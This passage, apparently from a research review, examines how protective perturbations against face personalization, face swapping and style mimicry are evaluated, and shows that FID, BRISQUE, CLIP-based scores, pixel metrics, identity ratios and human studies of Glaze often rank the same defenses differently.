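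No published study appears to have checked any of these replacements against human judgments of images generated from protected photos. They may well measure visible damage better than FID does, especially in small batches. But they all compare batches, so the objection about Anna and Ben applies to a pooled CMMD as well as a pooled FID. CMMD also relies on CLIP, which is a weak guide to whether two pictures show the same person. Some papers don't use distances between batches. *RotGuard* (2026), a defense against personalization, measures protection with ISM averaged over three face recognizers and with a second identity metric.

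### What a large rise in FID can show

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues write that large FID values indicate training failures "quite reliably", partly on the word of people who had trained more than 10,000 generative models. They also say FID works well for following a single training run, and they do not advise abandoning it. It is less reliable for comparing very different systems. A defense that makes a generator collapse into noise resembles a training failure, so the rise in FID from 140 to more than 300 that Guo and colleagues report probably reflects real and widespread damage, even with so few photos.

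A tester can check for such a collapse more reliably by using clean outputs as the reference instead of a few real photos, which removes differences unrelated to the defense. Generating 200 images for each of 50 people gives 10,000 clean outputs, and the same people, prompts and random seeds give 10,000 protected ones. A second clean batch with new seeds shows how large FID is when only chance separates two batches. If FID is 5 between the two clean batches and 150 between the clean and protected batches, the defense has changed the output substantially. A difference of 5 in FID between two defenses would be no larger than the variation between two runs without any defense.

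## No-reference quality scores

FID needs a large batch of images, but a no-reference quality score can rate a single one, which makes it convenient for the small tests common in research on safeguards. Baek and colleagues interpret these scores in the usual way, taking a worse-looking picture as a sign of a stronger defense. This interpretation assumes that the scores reflect how bad a picture looks to people and that a bad-looking picture does less harm, and neither assumption is safe.

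### How BRISQUE works

*No-Reference Image Quality Assessment in the Spatial Domain* (Mittal, Moorthy and Bovik, 2012) describes BRISQUE, which is based on how pixel values are distributed in ordinary photographs. Once a program evens out local differences in brightness and contrast, those values nearly follow a bell curve. Blur, noise and compression each change the curve's shape differently.

1. Normalize. For each pixel, the program takes the brightness I and the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the surrounding 7-by-7 patch, and computes (I − μ) / (σ + 1). A pixel with a brightness of 120, in a patch with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 19, gets the value 20/20 = 1.
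2. Fit a curve. The program fits a flexible version of the bell curve to all the normalized values and records its shape and variance, which gives two numbers.
3. Compare neighbors. It multiplies each value by the value next to it, in four directions, and fits a curve that may be lopsided to each set of products. Four numbers describe each curve, so this step adds 16.
4. Repeat at half size. The same 18 numbers from a shrunken copy of the image bring the total to 36.
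5. Convert to a score. A regression model that has learned from human ratings turns the 36 numbers into one. In the version that MathWorks distributes, scores usually lie between 0 and 100, and lower means better quality.

BRISQUE was trained and tested on human ratings of 779 damaged versions of 29 photos. The damage came from two forms of JPEG compression, white noise, blur and simulated transmission errors. On photos held back from training, BRISQUE's scores had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the human ratings. It did better than PSNR and SSIM, even though both compare the damaged image with the original.

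That result applies to the kinds of damage in the training set. A second collection contained 17 kinds, but Mittal and colleagues tested BRISQUE only on the four it had learned. They also left out the collection's one artificial image, because computer-made pictures need not follow the bell curve. According to the MathWorks documentation, an image must have at least one of the kinds of damage used in training. A defended generator's output is computer-made and may show warped features or repeated patterns, which were not among the five kinds BRISQUE was trained on.

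BRISQUE also has no information about faces. None of the 36 numbers records where in the picture a value occurred, so a sharp, well-lit eye in the middle of a cheek would hardly affect the score. And because BRISQUE uses only brightness, it would not penalize a face for being green.

### CLIP-IQA, LIQE and SER-FIQ

CLIP-IQA relies on CLIP, which can embed text as well as images. Wang, Chan and Loy (2022), in *Exploring CLIP for Assessing the Look and Feel of Images*, compare an image's embedding with the embeddings of two phrases, "Good photo." and "Bad photo." If the cosine similarities are s₁ and s₂, then:

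CLIP-IQA = e^(s₁) / ( e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) )

The score is above 0.5 when the image is closer to "Good photo." It requires no training on quality ratings, and a tester can measure something else by changing the phrases, for example to ones describing a natural photo and a synthetic photo.

LIQE also starts from CLIP, but Zhang, Zhai and colleagues trained it further on human ratings (*Blind Image Quality Assessment via Vision-Language Correspondence*, 2023). It compares the image with 495 sentences, one for each combination of nine scene types, 11 distortion types and five quality levels, from "bad" (1) to "perfect" (5). The score is the average quality level, weighted by probability. An image with a 70% probability of being "fair" (3) and a 30% probability of being "good" (4) scores 3.3.

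SER-FIQ, which some defense papers call SER-FQA, measures how useful a face image is to a face recognizer. *SER-FIQ* (Terhörst, Kolf and colleagues, 2020) switches off random parts of a recognizer to make 100 variants, each of which produces an embedding of the same image. If the average distance between these embeddings is D, the score is about 2 / (1 + e^D). The score is 1 when the embeddings are identical and 0.54 when D is 1. The calculation doesn't compare the face with a photo of the victim, so a clear picture of a stranger can score as high as a clear picture of her.

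Terhörst and colleagues also tested whether BRISQUE scores could be used to identify the faces that a recognizer tends to get wrong. Discarding the faces with the worst scores should then have reduced the recognizer's error rate, but in most cases the rate rose. A poor BRISQUE score is therefore weak evidence that software can no longer recognize the face.

### Agreement with human quality ratings

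The table shows rank correlations between the general quality scores and human ratings of quality, ignoring the sign.

| Images | BRISQUE | CLIP-IQA | LIQE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photos with artificial damage (LIVE) | 0.94 | – | 0.97 |
| Ordinary photos (KonIQ-10k) | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Ordinary photos (LIVE-itW) | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Smartphone photos (SPAQ) | 0.48 | 0.74 | – |
| Face images, after retraining | 0.84 | – | 0.97 |
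| Generated images of people (AGHI-QA) | 0.42 | – | – |
| Generated images of many subjects (AIGCIQA2023) | – | 0.78 | – |

In Wang and colleagues' comparison, BRISQUE agreed with human ratings much less on ordinary photos than on the kind of artificially damaged images it was trained on. LIQE did far better on ordinary photos, but Zhang and colleagues had trained it on other images from the same collections.

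The most relevant evidence on pictures of people comes from *AGHI-QA* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025). In that study, 23 participants rated 4,000 images of people from ten generators on how natural the bodies looked, how many technical flaws there were and how attractive the picture was. BRISQUE's correlation with these ratings was only 0.42. DSL-FIQA, a face-quality network trained on part of the same ratings, reached 0.82, so the ratings were consistent enough for a program to predict.

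Malformed hands and feet were among the most common faults in these images. A hand with six fingers can have normal skin texture, which may be why BRISQUE did so badly.

Retraining can help. *Efficient Face Image Quality Assessment via Self-training and Knowledge Distillation* (2025) refitted BRISQUE to human ratings of face images and measured a correlation of 0.84. NIQE, a related score that does not learn from ratings, reached only 0.54 on the same images. A researcher who uses the standard version of BRISQUE does not get this benefit.

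*Bridging Adversarial and Collaborative Learning for AI-Generated Image Quality Assessment* (2026) reports that CLIP-IQA scores for generated images had a correlation of 0.78 for quality but 0.67 for authenticity, meaning how real the image looked. The paper may have used a retrained version of CLIP-IQA. Authenticity matters more than quality when harm depends on people believing the image.

### A defense that improved BRISQUE

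MetaCloak, a defense from 2024, is meant to work even if an attacker blurs or otherwise transforms the protected photos before fine-tuning. Its developers varied how many of a person's four training photos carried the perturbation, then measured BRISQUE and a subject detection score, which indicates whether the generated images still contain a detectable face.

| Protected photos | BRISQUE, standard training | Subject detection, standard training | BRISQUE, training with transformations | Subject detection, training with transformations |
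|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 14.61 | 0.958 | 19.06 | 0.934 |
| 1 of 4 | 14.70 | 0.928 | 24.39 | 0.911 |
| 2 of 4 | 16.12 | 0.897 | 25.81 | 0.840 |
| 3 of 4 | 17.80 | 0.794 | 23.59 | 0.655 |
| 4 of 4 | 19.87 | 0.068 | 12.98 | 0.486 |

Under standard training, BRISQUE rose as expected when more photos were protected. With transformations, protecting all four photos lowered it from 19.06 to 12.98. Taken literally, the lower score means the defense made the pictures look better, although subject detection fell by almost half.

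The same thing happened when the developers changed the perturbation budget and kept the transformations the same. At the largest budget, 32/255, BRISQUE was 16.96, compared with 21.78 for unprotected photos, while subject detection fell from 0.903 to 0.163.

The developers concluded that BRISQUE is not a faithful metric when the attacker applies transformations such as Gaussian filtering, a kind of blur, and they left it out of their main results. They trusted subject detection and a face-similarity score more because these matched their own impression of the images. Dropping an unfavorable score after seeing the results would normally be suspicious, but they published the BRISQUE figures in the supplement, and other quality scores support their decision. With all four photos protected, CLIP-IQA fell from 0.750 to 0.534 under the same transformations.

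The way BRISQUE works may explain this. Blur makes the curve of normalized values more sharply peaked, while white noise thins out its tails. If the attacker's blurring leaves the generated images soft and the perturbation adds sharp texture, the two effects could partly cancel and bring the curve closer to that of a clean photograph, even though people would see both flaws. No published experiment seems to have tested this.

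Even when BRISQUE moves in the right direction, the size of the change can be misleading. Under standard training, protecting the fourth photo raised BRISQUE by only two points, about as much as protecting the third had, but subject detection fell from 0.794 to 0.068.

The MetaCloak paper reports LIQE on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of 1 to 5, and its standard deviations are what one would expect if each image had been scored only as a pass or a fail. The LIQE value of 0.180 for MetaCloak under standard training therefore probably means that 18% of the images passed, and it can't be compared with an ordinary LIQE score.

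### Ruining the picture or replacing the face

Most of the defenses discussed so far, including MetaCloak, are designed to ruin the output. Others are designed to redirect it, so that a model trained on the victim's photos produces a clear picture of someone else. These defenses can succeed even when image quality is good, and good quality may even be part of the aim.

*Targeted Data Protection for Diffusion Model by Matching Training Trajectory* describes such a defense, TAFAP. The defender first fine-tunes a model on photos of a chosen target person and saves its weights along the way. The defender then adjusts the perturbation on the victim's photos until training on them moves the weights along nearly the same path. An attacker who fine-tunes on the protected photos should end up with a model of the target.

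The paper compares TAFAP with three earlier methods, using only the part of each that steers the model toward a target. T-ASPL is a targeted version of the method in *Anti-DreamBooth*, while Mist and ACE were designed to steer the model toward a chaotic pattern.

| Defense | Similarity to victim (ISM) | Similarity to target (ISM) | BRISQUE | SER-FIQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.536 | 0.042 | 1.40 | 0.78 |
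| T-ASPL | 0.226 | 0.147 | 23.69 | 0.48 |
| Mist | 0.368 | 0.108 | 26.70 | 0.65 |
| ACE | 0.405 | 0.177 | 32.74 | 0.67 |
| TAFAP | 0.202 | 0.393 | 11.51 | 0.80 |

If a worse picture means better protection, ACE is the strongest defense by BRISQUE, followed by Mist, T-ASPL and TAFAP. Ranking the defenses by how little the faces resemble the victim reverses this order, with ACE's faces the most similar. TAFAP's SER-FIQ score was slightly higher than with no defense, which would usually count as a complete failure. According to the paper, quality scores are weak evidence of this kind of protection unless the reader also checks whose face appears.

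Researchers don't always make clear whether a defense is meant to lower image quality or preserve it. The supplement to *No Way To Steal My Face* treats lower face quality as better and describes visual degradation as part of the intended effect, but it also credits the method with preserving photorealism. Averaged over seven generators, similarity to the victim fell from 0.47 to 0.22, while MagFace, one of the paper's two face-quality scores, fell only slightly, from 20.4 to 19.9. These numbers suggest that the defense changes the face more than it degrades the image. But if researchers don't state a defense's aim in advance, they can present either a fall in quality or the lack of one as a success.

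Redirection can also shift the harm to someone else. The target photos in the TAFAP experiments showed real people, so if an attacker asked for a sexual image of the victim, a fully successful defense would produce a sharp sexual image of another person who had not consented either. Using an invented face as the target would avoid this. It would not help much against an attacker who adds the victim's name, since strangers may find a clear picture with the wrong face more convincing than a ruined picture of the victim.

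### From ugly to harmless

People's ratings of a face's quality and of its likeness to a person can differ. In *F-Bench* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2024), 180 participants rated more than 12,000 generated, personalized and restored faces, with separate scales for quality and for how well a face kept the person's identity. Among six personalization methods, InstantID and FastComposer did well on identity but poorly on quality, while IP-Adapter-FaceID did the reverse. No defense was involved, so a generator can produce an ugly but recognizable face even without a protective perturbation.

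Zhang and colleagues point out that people easily recognize two parrots in a heavily blurred photo. Recognition has to rely on features that survive distortion, whereas a quality score has to rely on features that distortion changes. A large fall in quality may therefore reflect damage that doesn't stop viewers from recognizing a person, especially someone they know. A blotchy sexual image of a student can still identify and humiliate her if it circulates among her classmates.

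The best argument for quality scores is that a bad picture may be harder to believe, which matters when the harm depends on deception. But this depends on the type of flaw. A face that merges with the wallpaper shows that the image is fake, whereas blur, noise and compression can hide a generator's mistakes, and viewers expect them in a photo that was taken secretly or forwarded many times. BRISQUE was trained on these ordinary kinds of damage, so it may give a bad score to an image whose flaws make it more believable.

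A good-looking picture may also be less believable than a plain one. Liu and colleagues found that most of the face generators they tested scored lower on authenticity than on quality. A defense that removed some of the artificial polish could lower the quality ratings while making the face look more like a real photograph.

Quality scores have also measured realism poorly in face swapping. In *Visual Realism Assessment for Face-swap Videos* (2023), the no-reference video score FAST-VQA did not predict human ratings of realism well. Features from a deepfake detector predicted them best. *Rank-based No-reference Quality Assessment for Face Swapping* (2024) argues that a score computed from the swapped face alone can hardly detect distortions from inserting the new identity.

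Baek and colleagues include the share of generated faces that a liveness detection system accepts as genuine with high confidence, which is closer to measuring whether viewers would believe the faces are real. But such systems normally check whether a live person is in front of a camera, and a viewer scrolling through a group chat may be much easier to fool.

An attacker may also be able to repair a bad picture. Liu and colleagues tested nine face-restoration tools on low-quality photos, and the restored photos generally got better ratings for quality than for identity. If the tools work similarly on the output of a defended generator, the attacker could undo much of the visible damage, and the defense would protect the victim only to the extent that it had changed her face. A tester could check this by running the generator's output through a restoration tool before scoring it.

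## Why metrics rank the same defenses differently

Research on face swapping and photo editing relies heavily on MSE, PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS, four scores that compare the protected output with the clean one. The defenses that do best on these scores often differ from those that do best on identity scores, and even two scores for the same property can put the same defense at opposite ends of their rankings.

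### Four ways to measure a difference

Mean squared error (MSE) compares two images pixel by pixel. For images a and b with N pixel values each:

MSE = (1/N) × Σ (a_i − b_i)²

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts the same quantity on a logarithmic scale, in decibels, where M is the largest possible pixel value:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀( M² / MSE )

A larger difference means a higher MSE and a lower PSNR, and researchers count both as stronger protection. Suppose one defense makes the generator brighten the whole picture by 20 steps on the 0–255 scale. The MSE is 400 and the PSNR is 22.1 dB. Another defense makes the generator replace the victim's eyes, nose and mouth with a stranger's, which changes 5% of the pixel values by 60 steps. The MSE is 0.05 × 60² = 180 and the PSNR is 25.6 dB. The first defense ranks higher on both metrics, even though everyone would still recognize the victim in the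 brighter picture.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches of the two images:

SSIM = (2μ_a μ_b + C₁)(2σ_ab + C₂) / ( (μ_a² + μ_b² + C₁)(σ_a² + σ_b² + C₂) )

- μ is a patch's average brightness and σ² is its variance.
- σ_ab is the covariance, which is high when the two patches have the same pattern of light and dark.
- C₁ and C₂ are small constants.

SSIM gives identical patches a score of 1. If we ignore the constants in its formula, brightening a patch from an average of 100 to 120 lowers the score only to 24,000/24,400 = 0.98, because the pattern stays the same. But if the defense adds unrelated noise with a variance of 300 to a patch with a variance of 100, SSIM falls to 200/500 = 0.4, even if viewers can easily recognize the face under the noise.

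Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) compares two images using a pretrained neural network. At each location in several of the network's layers, it subtracts one image's features from the other's, multiplies the differences by learned weights and squares them. It then averages the results over locations in each layer and adds up the layer averages.

The weights in LPIPS come from human judgments. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, collected 484,000 judgments, mostly by asking people which of two distorted image patches was closer to an original. LPIPS matches what people see better than MSE does. For example, blur looks like a large change but alters pixel values only slightly, so MSE stays low.

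However, the patches measured only 64 by 64 pixels. Zhang and colleagues kept them small partly to limit the influence of what a picture shows, because people can compare images in several ways. A red circle, for example, resembles a red square in color and a blue circle in shape. People can also compare pictures by whether they show the same woman, but the participants weren't asked to do that. LPIPS did agree well with judgments of likeness in the studies of edited and invented faces, but little besides the face changed in those pictures.

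A comparison of two outputs can also reflect changes that the defense did not cause. *NullSwap* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested four earlier defenses on five face-swapping generators, using ArcFace to compare the output from each protected image with the output from the clean one. On three of the generators, similarity stayed between 0.88 and 0.99, so the defenses had barely changed the face. On DiffSwap, it was 0.64 to 0.66. The paper describes DiffSwap's output as unstable, so much of that drop may not come from the defenses. As with FID, a second clean run with new random seeds would show how much the output varies without any defense.

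### Seven defenses and eight generators

The Proactive Defense Benchmark, by Baek and colleagues, is the broadest comparison of these scores. It tests seven defenses on faces from CelebA-HQ, against three generators that edit attributes such as hair or age and five that swap faces. Five defenses optimize the perturbation against the generator under test. The other two, SCOL and NullSwap, try to hide the person's identity and do not need access to the generator.

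The main table has one score from each of four families: MSE for pixel differences, LPIPS for perceptual differences, a new calibrated identity ratio for identity, and BRISQUE for visual quality. The researchers also average each defense's ranks on the four scores. These are the defenses that did best on each measure:

| Generator | MSE | LPIPS | Identity ratio | BRISQUE | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
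| StarGAN (editing) | Anti-Forgery | Anti-Forgery | Anti-Forgery | Latent Attack | Anti-Forgery |
| StyleCLIP (editing) | PGD | PGD | Latent Attack | PGD | PGD |
| DiffAE (editing) | PGD | Latent Attack | NullSwap | PGD | PGD |
| SimSwap (swapping) | PGD | PGD | Latent Attack | Disrupting | PGD |
| pSp-mix (swapping) | PGD | PGD | NullSwap | PGD | PGD |
| BlendFace (swapping) | PGD | PGD | Latent Attack | NullSwap | PGD |
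| DiffSwap (swapping) | Latent Attack | Latent Attack | Latent Attack | DF-RAP | Latent Attack |
| DiffFace (swapping) | Latent Attack | Latent Attack | Latent Attack | SCOL | NullSwap |

MSE and LPIPS rank the same defense first on seven of the eight generators. MSE and the identity ratio do so on only three, and BRISQUE and the identity ratio on none of them. PGD, which simply makes the output as different as possible, ranks first by MSE on five generators but on none by the identity ratio.

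Baek and colleagues conclude that identity scores and scores that measure differences between outputs capture "orthogonal" aspects of a defense. In their analysis, the difference scores correlated strongly with one another but only weakly with the identity ratio, and BRISQUE had almost no correlation with any other metric.

The published table suggests that whether MSE and the identity ratio rank defenses similarly depends on the generator. The rank correlation between the two metrics is between −0.54 and 0.32 on six generators, but 0.75 on DiffFace and 0.88 on DiffSwap. These figures are rough because they are based on only seven defenses. A plausible reason for the closer agreement is that DiffFace and DiffSwap are both diffusion models, whose repeated denoising weakens perturbations aimed at pixels. In a test on DiffAE, increasing the number of denoising steps from 10 to 200 cut PGD's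 MSE from 0.120 to 0.019. If most defenses barely affect a generator, the few that still work will score highest on both metrics.

### The calibrated identity ratio

A weak generator can make a defense look stronger than it is. Baek and colleagues correct for this with:

identity ratio = 1 − L(x, G(x)) / L(x, G(protected x))

Here x is the original photo, G is the generator and L is the identity distance, 1 minus the cosine similarity used in ISM.

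If A is the distance without a defense and B is the distance with one, a fraction A/B of the final distance was there already, and the defense contributed the remaining 1 − A/B, or (B − A)/B. For example, if the generator alone moves the face by 0.4 and the defense brings the distance to 0.5, the ratio is 1 − 0.4/0.5 = 0.2, so the defense accounts for only a fifth of the distance.

The ratio doesn't measure how exposed the victim still is. If a better generator moves the face by only 0.1 and protection brings the distance to 0.2, the ratio is 0.5. The defense looks more than twice as effective, although it added the same 0.1 and the generated face is much closer to the victim. Testers should publish the final distance with the ratio, especially when they compare generators.

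The benchmark also sets negative ratios to zero. A ratio is negative when protection makes the output more like the victim. Suppose half the images have a ratio of 0.2 and the other half −0.2. The average is zero, but it becomes 0.1 if the negative ratios are set to zero before averaging. A small positive average may therefore appear even when a defense gives no overall protection.

For one photo and one generator, A is the same for every defense, so the ratio ranks defenses as the final distance from the victim would. The ratio can still reverse the conclusions of earlier papers, because many of them measured the identity distance between the clean and protected outputs instead. On DiffAE, Latent Attack has the highest clean-to-protected distance of the seven defenses, 0.51, but an identity ratio of only 0.01. Its output differs a lot from the clean output but is no further from the victim.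 Baek and colleagues attribute the high distance mainly to damage in the background, with the face largely intact.

### NullSwap on DiffAE

NullSwap does the reverse, changing the identity but very little else. Wang and colleagues designed it on the view that a face swap harms people because it resembles them, "somehow regardless of the visual quality". NullSwap alters the source photo so that a face recognizer extracts the wrong identity, and a face swapper that relies on such a recognizer then draws a different person.

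| Defense on DiffAE | MSE | LPIPS | Identity ratio | BRISQUE | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.1186 | 0.4070 | 0.1183 | 96.5 | 1.75 |
| SCOL | 0.0546 | 0.1759 | 0.3769 | 38.4 | 2.50 |
| Latent Attack | 0.0619 | 0.4598 | 0.0117 | 28.1 | 3.50 |
| NullSwap | 0.0053 | 0.0353 | 0.5028 | 28.2 | 4.25 |
| DF-RAP | 0.0186 | 0.1301 | 0.0215 | 33.4 | 4.25 |
| Disrupting | 0.0178 | 0.1757 | 0.0275 | 19.5 | 4.75 |
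| Anti-Forgery | 0.0020 | 0.0315 | 0.0105 | 12.5 | 7.00 |

NullSwap's identity ratio of 0.5028 is the highest in the table, but its MSE is only 0.0053. The benchmark's PSNR values imply that pixel values ran from −1 to 1, so this MSE corresponds to a typical change of about nine steps on the 0 to 255 scale. A tester who looked only at MSE would conclude that NullSwap had almost no effect.

Some of these figures should be read with caution. Baek and colleagues rebuilt NullSwap from its published description, and their version changes the protected photo more than the original did (a PSNR of 30.5 instead of 41.3). In their robustness tests, a slight blur raised NullSwap's LPIPS on DiffAE from 0.035 to 0.268 but did not affect its scores on most other generators, so the 0.035 may be an error. The same blur raised MSE to 0.0154, still the second lowest of the seven, and left the identity ratio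 at 0.47. On FFHQ, another face dataset, NullSwap again had an MSE of about 0.005 and the highest identity ratio.

NullSwap's training also used ArcFace, the recognizer used to compute the ratio, so people might see less change than the ratio suggests, but nobody has tested this by asking them.

### Eight protections against personalization

Scores also disagree in tests of personalization, where the generated pictures have no matching clean versions. Ye and colleagues scored their eight defenses on faces from VGGFace2 and averaged the results over four perturbation budgets. CLIP-IQAC in the table is related to CLIP-IQA but also takes the prompt into account.

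| Score | Strongest protection | Weakest protection |
|---|---|---|
| FID | MetaCloak (381) | FSGM (329) |
| BRISQUE | PhotoGuard (19.9) | FSGM (−3.2) |
| LIQE | ASPL (1.02) | PhotoGuard (1.99) |
| CLIP-IQA | SimAC (0.526) | SDS (0.784) |
| CLIP-IQAC | ASPL (−0.411) | PhotoGuard (−0.112) |
| PSNR | SimAC (8.22) | SDS (8.92) |

PhotoGuard is the best of the eight on BRISQUE and the worst on LIQE, although both metrics are supposed to measure how bad a picture looks. Three of the defenses, including ASPL, also score better on BRISQUE than the unprotected output (9.8). This may be because LIQE and the CLIP scores depend on a picture's content, while BRISQUE depends only on its pixel statistics.

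PSNR is of little use here. Unprotected outputs already score only 9.18 dB, meaning their pixels typically differ from those in the person's photos by 89 intensity levels, as expected for a new picture with a new pose and background. The best defense lowers PSNR by less than 1 dB.

The defense with the highest FID also changes with the budget, from SimAC at 4/255 to MetaCloak at 16/255. Whether the smaller budget protects anyone at all depends on the baseline. Ye and colleagues give two FID values for unprotected output, 200 in one table and 283 in another, without explaining the difference. At 4/255, all eight defenses have an FID above 200, but five are below 283.

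### After compression and resizing

Photos rarely reach an attacker exactly as the owner saved them. In *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?*, Sun, Lan and colleagues (2026) saved 100 protected portraits as JPEG files at quality 75, halved their size and gave them to the generators. The table shows the scores for edited images before and after this processing.

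| Defense | SSIM | LPIPS | FID | BRISQUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DF-RAP | 0.513 → 0.881 | 0.461 → 0.164 | 139.6 → 32.5 | 29.2 → 28.5 |
| Anti-Forgery | 0.842 → 0.892 | 0.199 → 0.160 | 39.3 → 31.0 | 24.0 → 28.3 |
| FaceShield | 0.871 → 0.884 | 0.103 → 0.098 | 45.6 → 51.0 | 27.2 → 34.6 |
| FaceLock | 0.520 → 0.602 | 0.383 → 0.349 | 56.3 → 56.6 | 7.3 → 5.2 |

SSIM and LPIPS show all four defenses getting weaker after the photos were compressed and shrunk. BRISQUE hardly changed for DF-RAP, even though that defense lost most of its effect. FID and BRISQUE rose for FaceShield, probably because the processing itself made the output softer or blockier, although a rise would normally indicate stronger protection. Testers could check this by putting unprotected photos through the same steps and using the resulting images as the reference.

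The defenses in this table were tested against different generators, so the rows don't provide a fair ranking. Sun and colleagues also tested four defenses against a single generator, Hallo, which turns a portrait into a video of the person talking. Before processing, Silencer-I ranked first on SSIM and on a lip-sync score. Mist ranked first on FID and on how far the mouth moved from its position in the clean video, and a version of AdvDM ranked first on PSNR. After processing, Mist ranked first on SSIM and Silencer-I fell to third. Neither comparison includes human ratings or a face-recognition score, so it is unclear how recognizable the people were.

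The benchmark's robustness tests do include identity. On StarGAN, Anti-Forgery has the best average rank of the seven defenses and NullSwap has the worst. After JPEG compression at quality 70, Anti-Forgery's identity ratio falls from 0.41 to 0.02, while NullSwap's stays at 0.28 and becomes the highest.

### Average rank as a remedy

Baek and colleagues combine scores that have different scales by averaging their ranks. On DiffAE, NullSwap ranks sixth on MSE and LPIPS, first on identity and fourth on BRISQUE, so its average rank is (6 + 6 + 1 + 4)/4 = 4.25. Latent Attack, which leaves the face largely intact, does better, at (2 + 1 + 6 + 5)/4 = 3.50.

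This order depends on the weights. MSE and LPIPS both measure how much the output changed and usually agree, so an equally weighted average of the four metrics counts that property twice. Averaging their ranks and counting the result once gives NullSwap an average of (6 + 1 + 4)/3 = 3.67 and Latent Attack (1.5 + 6 + 5)/3 = 4.17, which reverses their order. The benchmark provides no evidence that the four scores matter equally to the person depicted, or that any other set of weights would be right.

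Ranking also discards the size of differences. On DiffFace, Latent Attack leads on MSE, LPIPS and the identity ratio, but loses first place to NullSwap because it comes last on BRISQUE. All seven BRISQUE scores on that generator lie between 1.4 and 2.0, on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 100. Viewers are unlikely to notice a difference that small, yet it puts Latent Attack six places behind the leader on that metric.

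The average rank also leaves out how visible the protection is. SCOL ranks second on DiffAE, but its protected photos have a PSNR of only 18.6 against the originals, while the other methods in the benchmark's visibility test reach 30 or more. Many people would not want to post a photo that had changed so much.

Baek and colleagues support the average rank with sample outputs from high-ranked and low-ranked defenses, and observe that those from the high-ranked defenses look more disrupted. The paper and its appendices include no study with human raters. The samples also can't show whether a better rank means less harm, because MSE, LPIPS and BRISQUE already measure mostly visible disruption.

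An older combined score, the "comprehensive" success rate described in the benchmark's appendix, has a more serious flaw. It counts an image as protected if MSE exceeds 0.05, LPIPS exceeds 0.35 or the identity distance exceeds 0.6, so an image can count without passing the identity threshold. Latent Attack's averages on DiffAE pass the first two thresholds. A stricter rule for face swapping would require the identity to change in every image that counts as protected, regardless of changes to the background. That rule would be wrong for nudification, which leaves the real face in place.

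## Human studies of safeguards

Researchers can show people the generated images and ask whether the protection worked. This helps when two automated scores rank the same defenses differently, because a third score can't show which is right. The largest studies of this kind concern artistic style. Two of them tested the same tool, Glaze, and reached very different conclusions, partly because the second used stronger attacks and partly because its raters answered a different question.

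### Artists rate Glaze

Glaze is a free program that adds a perturbation to artworks so that a generator fine-tuned on them learns a different style. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) considered direct feedback from professional artists the only reliable measure of its success, and 1,156 artists took part in their first survey.

The researchers imitated 13 artists, made up of nine historical painters and four living professionals who had agreed to it. They used 23 conditions, varying factors such as the generator and the share of an artist's work that was perturbed. For each attempt, participants saw four original works and four imitations, and rated the protection on a five-point scale from "not successful at all" to "very successful". At least ten participants rated each attempt. The artists' success rate is the share of participants who chose one of the top two ratings.

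The researchers also used CLIP to sort each imitation into one of 40 art genres. They counted the protection as successful if the imitated artist's genre was not among CLIP's top three predictions.

| Generator and imitated artists | Artists' rate, no Glaze | CLIP rate, no Glaze | Artists' rate, Glaze | CLIP rate, Glaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, living | 4.6% | 2.4% | 94.3% | 96.4% |
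| Stable Diffusion, historical | 4.2% | 1.3% | 93.3% | 96.0% |
| DALL·E-mega, living | 31.9% | 6.4% | 97.4% | 97.4% |
| DALL·E-mega, historical | 29.8% | 5.8% | 96.8% | 97.1% |

Artists' ratings and the CLIP measure nearly agree for Stable Diffusion but not for DALL·E-mega, a weaker generator. With DALL·E-mega, artists rated Glaze's protection a success almost a third of the time even when it hadn't been applied, because the imitations were poor. CLIP's rate was only about 6%, since a badly painted landscape can still look Impressionist. Shan and colleagues point out that CLIP detects only a change of genre, whereas an imitation can also fail because the picture is too poor to use. Attempts to get around Glaze often reduce image quality, so they judged those attempts by artists' ratings alone.

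The close match for Stable Diffusion is weaker evidence for CLIP than it looks, because the figures are averages over whole conditions and nearly all of them are close to 0% or 100%. As with faces, almost any score gets such clear cases right.

The raters also had a stake in the outcome, since 97% expected AI imitation to make some artists' jobs less secure. The study recruited them through professional networks. They gave unprotected art low ratings, so they did not approve of everything. But artists may reject an imitation that a customer would accept. Several participants said they could see differences from the originals when they looked closely, but doubted that the general public would notice.

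### Imitations compared in pairs

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested Glaze and two other protection tools against someone actively trying to defeat them. They considered automated scores unreliable for judging style, so they used crowd workers instead. Their paper, *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI*, appeared in 2025 at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference.

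For each of ten artists, half of them living, the researchers fine-tuned generators on the original works and on protected versions, then gave both the same ten prompts, such as "a piano". Raters saw one picture from each, next to samples of the artist's work. They chose the picture with the higher quality and, separately, the one that fit the artist's style better. Five raters judged each pair, and for each question:

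success rate = (votes for the picture made from protected art) / (10 prompts × 5 raters)

"Success" here means the imitator's success. If protection makes no difference, each of the two pictures gets half the votes on average, so the success rate is 50%. If protection always spoils the imitation, the rate is close to 0%.

The median rate was above 40% for all three tools with the best single method of circumvention. Results for style and quality were similar, so the researchers averaged them. Rates were about the same for living artists (43.5%), whose work was probably rare in the generator's training data, as for historical ones (42.2%).

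Glaze did worse than its developers had reported, even when nobody tried to circumvent it. In the developers' own survey, imitations failed in about 4% of cases without protection and succeeded in about 6% with it. A rater comparing the two should prefer the imitation of protected art only if it succeeded or the unprotected one failed, which would happen in at most 10% of comparisons. Hönig and colleagues found that raters preferred it in 30%, and they attribute the gap mainly to small differences in how they trained the generator.

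Careless raters could also explain part of the gap, because random answers pull the rate toward 50%. In a pilot, the answers were barely better than chance. The researchers then added a training session and test questions with obvious answers, and accepted only raters who got at least 80% of the test questions right. Half of all answers would have to be random to raise a true rate of 10% to 30%. A rater who guessed that often would get about 75% of the test questions right, which is below the cutoff, so guessing is unlikely to account for the whole gap.

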